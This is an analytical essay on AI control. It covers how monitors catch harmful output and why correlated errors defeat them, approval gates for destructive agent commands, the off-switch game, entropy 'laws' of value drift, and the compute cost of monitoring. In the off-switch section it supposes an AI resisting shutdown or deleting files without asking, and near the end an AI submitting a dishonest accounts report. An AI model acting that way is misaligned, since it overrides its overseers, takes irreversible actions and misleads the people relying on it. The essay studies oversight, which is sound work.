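Suppose an AI system sends 100,000 messages a day, 10 of which are harmful, and the staff have time to read 100. An automatic monitor flags 99 per cent of the harmful messages and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A second, equally accurate monitor can recheck the flagged messages.

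| Arrangement | Messages flagged | Harmful messages the staff find |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read 100 messages at random | – | 0.01 |
| One monitor | 1,010 | 1 |
| Two monitors that make separate mistakes | 20 | 9.8 |
| Two monitors that make the same mistakes | 1,010 | 1 |

Two good monitors let the same staff find almost a thousand times as many harmful messages. But this improvement depends on the monitors making different mistakes, which two copies of the same AI model probably won't do.

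Yampolskiy's side can answer that the monitors then need controlling too. He quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who argued that if people face a control problem when they switch on an AI, an AI that switches on another AI faces one as well. This is a serious objection to using one superintelligence to guard another. But Yampolskiy also quotes Gans's three conditions for a control problem: the AI's interests differ from those of whoever switches it on, it would want more resources than weaker agents hold, and it is more powerful than whoever switches it on. A small monitor that can only output "flag" or "pass" doesn't meet the last condition, so it doesn't need a monitor of its own.

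However, such a monitor may be too weak to detect harm in the work of a much more capable system. How much this matters depends on the task. Checking a finished sudoku is far easier than solving it, so a simple program can check the answers of a much more capable solver, but nobody has a quick way to check whether an economic plan will look wise in ten years.

Yampolskiy also cites the physicist David Wolpert's proof that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. The proof allows a chain in which staff control the monitor and the monitor controls the AI system, but it is a reason to make sure that the AI system can't influence the monitor.

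### Two cybernetic accounts from 2026

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; requisite variety; and subsystems whose goals fit the main one.

Their definition is about what people can achieve, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI has taken it over. People can also be in control without directing everything, as a shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes but not what each sheep does. Chin and colleagues agree with Yampolskiy that nobody has absolute control. They treat this as normal for companies and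 governments as well as for AI, which seems the more reasonable view.

They deal with energy by counting physical capacity as part of requisite variety. Their examples of insufficient variety are a heater too weak to keep a room warm in a blizzard, a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, and a firefighter whose hose doesn't reach the fire. This accounts for energy, but it gives one name to faults with different remedies. The heater needs more power, and the thermostat needs more frequent readings. It also means variety no longer has a single unit. A heater with four settings has 2 bits of variety by Ashby's measure, whether its top setting is 2,000 watts or 200.

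Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do, a distinction that is more useful for overseeing AI. A company's engineers may be able to shut down an AI service within a second, but if its rules require a board meeting first, the company can't respond to a problem faster than the board can meet and decide.

In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply cybernetics to AI agents, systems in which a language model plans, uses software tools and acts on the results over many steps. They call control "ultimately an information-flow problem" and credit the insight to Wiener and Shannon. They argue that if a channel can't carry corrections as fast as the disturbances require, control fails because of the channel, not because the actuator is too weak.

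Control can fail because the channel is too slow, but it can also fail because the actuator is too weak. In the example x → 2x + u, a deviation that starts at 1.2 keeps growing even with perfect information if the actuator can supply at most 1. Wang and colleagues also write that the uncertainty left in the output is at least the uncertainty in the environment minus the channel's capacity. This bound leaves out the uncertainty that a passive buffer, such as a tortoise's shell, removes without using any information.

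Wang and colleagues leave out energy, which does little harm in their examples because an agent that edits software draws on a data centre's power supply. The failures they describe come from how agents use information. For example, an agent runs a test that fails, and the result goes into its record, but the agent continues with its old plan. The feedback loop is open because the agent would have taken the same next action without the result. Wang and colleagues propose software that blocks further edits until the agent has diagnosed the failure. Over a long task, old plans and long printouts can also bury the original instructions, so they recommend repeating the goal every 20 to 50 steps.

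They would also sort an agent's commands into those that only read information, those that someone can undo, and those that destroy something. A destructive command would need a person's approval, however confident the agent was. This is a practical answer to Wiener's problem of delay, because the machine waits for a person only when nobody could repair the damage later. If 5 of an agent's 1,000 commands an hour are destructive, a reviewer who takes 30 seconds over each spends two and a half minutes an hour on them. The sorting has to be right, however, because some commands, such as sending an email, destroy nothing on the computer but still can't be undone.

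### The off switch as a message

Asking for approval works only if the machine waits for the answer. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used what they called the off-switch game to study when a machine would have a reason to wait.

A robot that wants whatever is best for a person is considering an action worth U to that person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Acting gives the average value of U, and switching off gives zero. If the robot waits, a person who makes no mistakes allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the average of U with negative values replaced by zero, which can't be less than either alternative.

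For example, suppose the robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to the action being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once gives 2 on average, and waiting gives 6. Pressing the switch informs the robot that U is negative, and the robot stops because stopping then serves its objective, whereas a circuit breaker would stop it whatever its objective.

The message is worth less to a robot that is already confident. If the person makes mistakes with probability e, waiting is better than acting only when e is smaller than the robot's own chance of being wrong. The table shows this for an action worth either 10 or −10.

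| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Information in a reliable answer | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.97 bits | 40% of the time |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 5% of the time |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 1% of the time |

A robot that is 99 per cent confident would therefore ignore a person who is wrong one time in twenty. That is the right choice if its confidence is justified, but if it isn't, the person can't switch the robot off when it matters most. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a programmer's mistake in describing what people value can remove a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. Wiener had expected something like this when he compared intelligent machines to slaves and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence don't go together.

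The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. In 2024 Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that a robot with the right aims will sometimes avoid being switched off even by a perfectly rational person.

Suppose an assistant program could delete some files. Such files are important four times in five, so an owner who knows nothing more would refuse if asked. But the program has checked these files and found that they are junk, so it serves the owner best by deleting them without asking. A program with bad aims would also delete files without asking, and the owner can't tell which kind she has. More communication doesn't always solve this problem. Garber and colleagues found that letting a program and its owner exchange limited messages can make the program defer to the owner less often.

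The off-switch game therefore doesn't show that people can rely on a switch, because the effect of a switch that works as a message depends on the machine's aims and on what the machine believes about the person pressing it. A breaker that the machine can't reach avoids both problems, but it can only be used to stop the machine.

### Entropy laws of alignment

Several recent preprints claim that AI systems drift from their intended goals the way physical systems drift towards disorder. If this drift were due to the second law of thermodynamics, it would be inevitable, and physics might set a minimum amount of energy for correcting it.

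*Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a proposed "Second Law of Intelligence". Under this law, a system's "ethical entropy", a measure of how far it has diverged from human goals, rises unless people keep doing alignment work. The preprint estimates an effective rate of 0.012 nats per step. A steady rise at that rate would add one bit in about 58 steps.

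The 0.012 nats per step describe the system's behaviour, not the arrangement of particles in its chips, so multiplying them by Boltzmann's constant and room temperature gives an energy, about 5 × 10⁻²³ joules per step, that has no physical meaning. The electricity needed to retrain a model depends on the chips and the training method. The difference between behavioural drift and physical entropy also appears in storage, where a model's file can go a year without drifting although the second law of thermodynamics applies to the disk throughout.

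A system can give the same dangerous answer every time, so disorder alone does not measure harm. Any measure of ethical entropy has to include a human judgement about which answers are acceptable.

*Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (2026) more carefully calls its law an engineering principle, not a physical law, and warns that equating the two would create false expectations of precise measurement. It also claims that physical entropy is irreversible, whereas outside constraints can suppress "intelligence entropy". This contrast is misleading, because physical entropy can also be lowered from outside, as when a refrigerator cools its contents. But the preprint is right that its principle doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

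The "Second Law of Value" in *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) has firmer mathematics. An agent bets on events using its own probabilities p, while the true probabilities are q and the odds on offer reflect a baseline r. Its average rate of growth is

G = D(q‖r) − D(q‖p),

where D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p) measures how far p is from q and is never negative. The first term is what a perfectly informed agent could gain, and the second is the loss from having a wrong model, which the preprint calls dissipation.

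Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the odds treat it as fair. An agent that knows the true chance grows its money by 0.020 nats per toss, or about 2 per cent. An agent that believes heads comes up 80 per cent of the time does 0.105 nats worse per toss, so its money shrinks by about 8 per cent per toss.

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* acknowledges that this "dissipation" is lost money, not heat, and describes its law as a structural analogy that doesn't follow from statistical physics. But it goes too far in calling alignment a "value law", because reducing this loss would not by itself align an AI system with people. A burglar who knows exactly how an alarm works has an accurate model and wastes little effort, but his goals are still bad for the homeowner.

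None of these laws therefore makes drift inevitable. Whether a particular AI system drifts, and how fast, is something its developers have to measure.

### What monitoring costs in compute

Monitoring takes compute, the processing capacity that also runs the AI system. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number set in training) for every word or part of a word it reads or writes. The extra compute for a monitor therefore depends mainly on its size and how much it reads.

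| Monitor | What it reads | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth of the system's size | Everything, once | 1% |
| One-tenth of the system's size | Everything, once | 10% |
| Same size as the system | One task in 20, once | 5% |
| Same size as the system | Everything, once | 100% |
| Same size as the system | The whole record again after each of 100 steps | About 5,000% |

The last monitor uses so much computing because it reprocesses old material at every step. Saving its earlier work would avoid most of this. Some useful monitors need no language model. Wang and colleagues recommend using simple statistics on an agent's recent actions to detect when it keeps making the same failed edit. They describe such monitors as low-cost without giving figures, but counting repeated commands clearly takes far less computing than running the agent.

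A monitor also needs little energy to read a short text. One with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to read 1,000 words. At the rate Kimpson and colleagues measured on an A100 chip, this takes between 220 and 440 joules, which the 2,000-watt heater uses in about a fifth of a second or less. But if New Carlisle ran at full capacity with a monitor one-tenth the size of its AI systems, the monitor would use about 94 of the site's 1,037 megawatts. A company could afford that, though one competing closely with others might prefer to use the compute for its product.

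Waiting for the monitor may be a greater burden than running it. Suppose an agent takes an action every tenth of a second and each check takes half a second. If the agent waits for every check, it works at one-sixth of its speed without checks. If only one action in a hundred is irreversible and the agent waits only before those, it slows down by about 5 per cent, and the monitor can check the other actions afterwards.

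So compute limits the most thorough kinds of monitoring, but it isn't the main obstacle to controlling AI. Staff time runs out sooner, as in the example of the 1,010 flagged messages, and some monitors lack the evidence they need. Suppose an AI system that manages a company's accounts reports that all the money is there. An honest system and a dishonest one could write the same report, so no monitor, however large, could tell from the report alone which one wrote it. A program with access to the bank's own records could check the report with a single subtraction.
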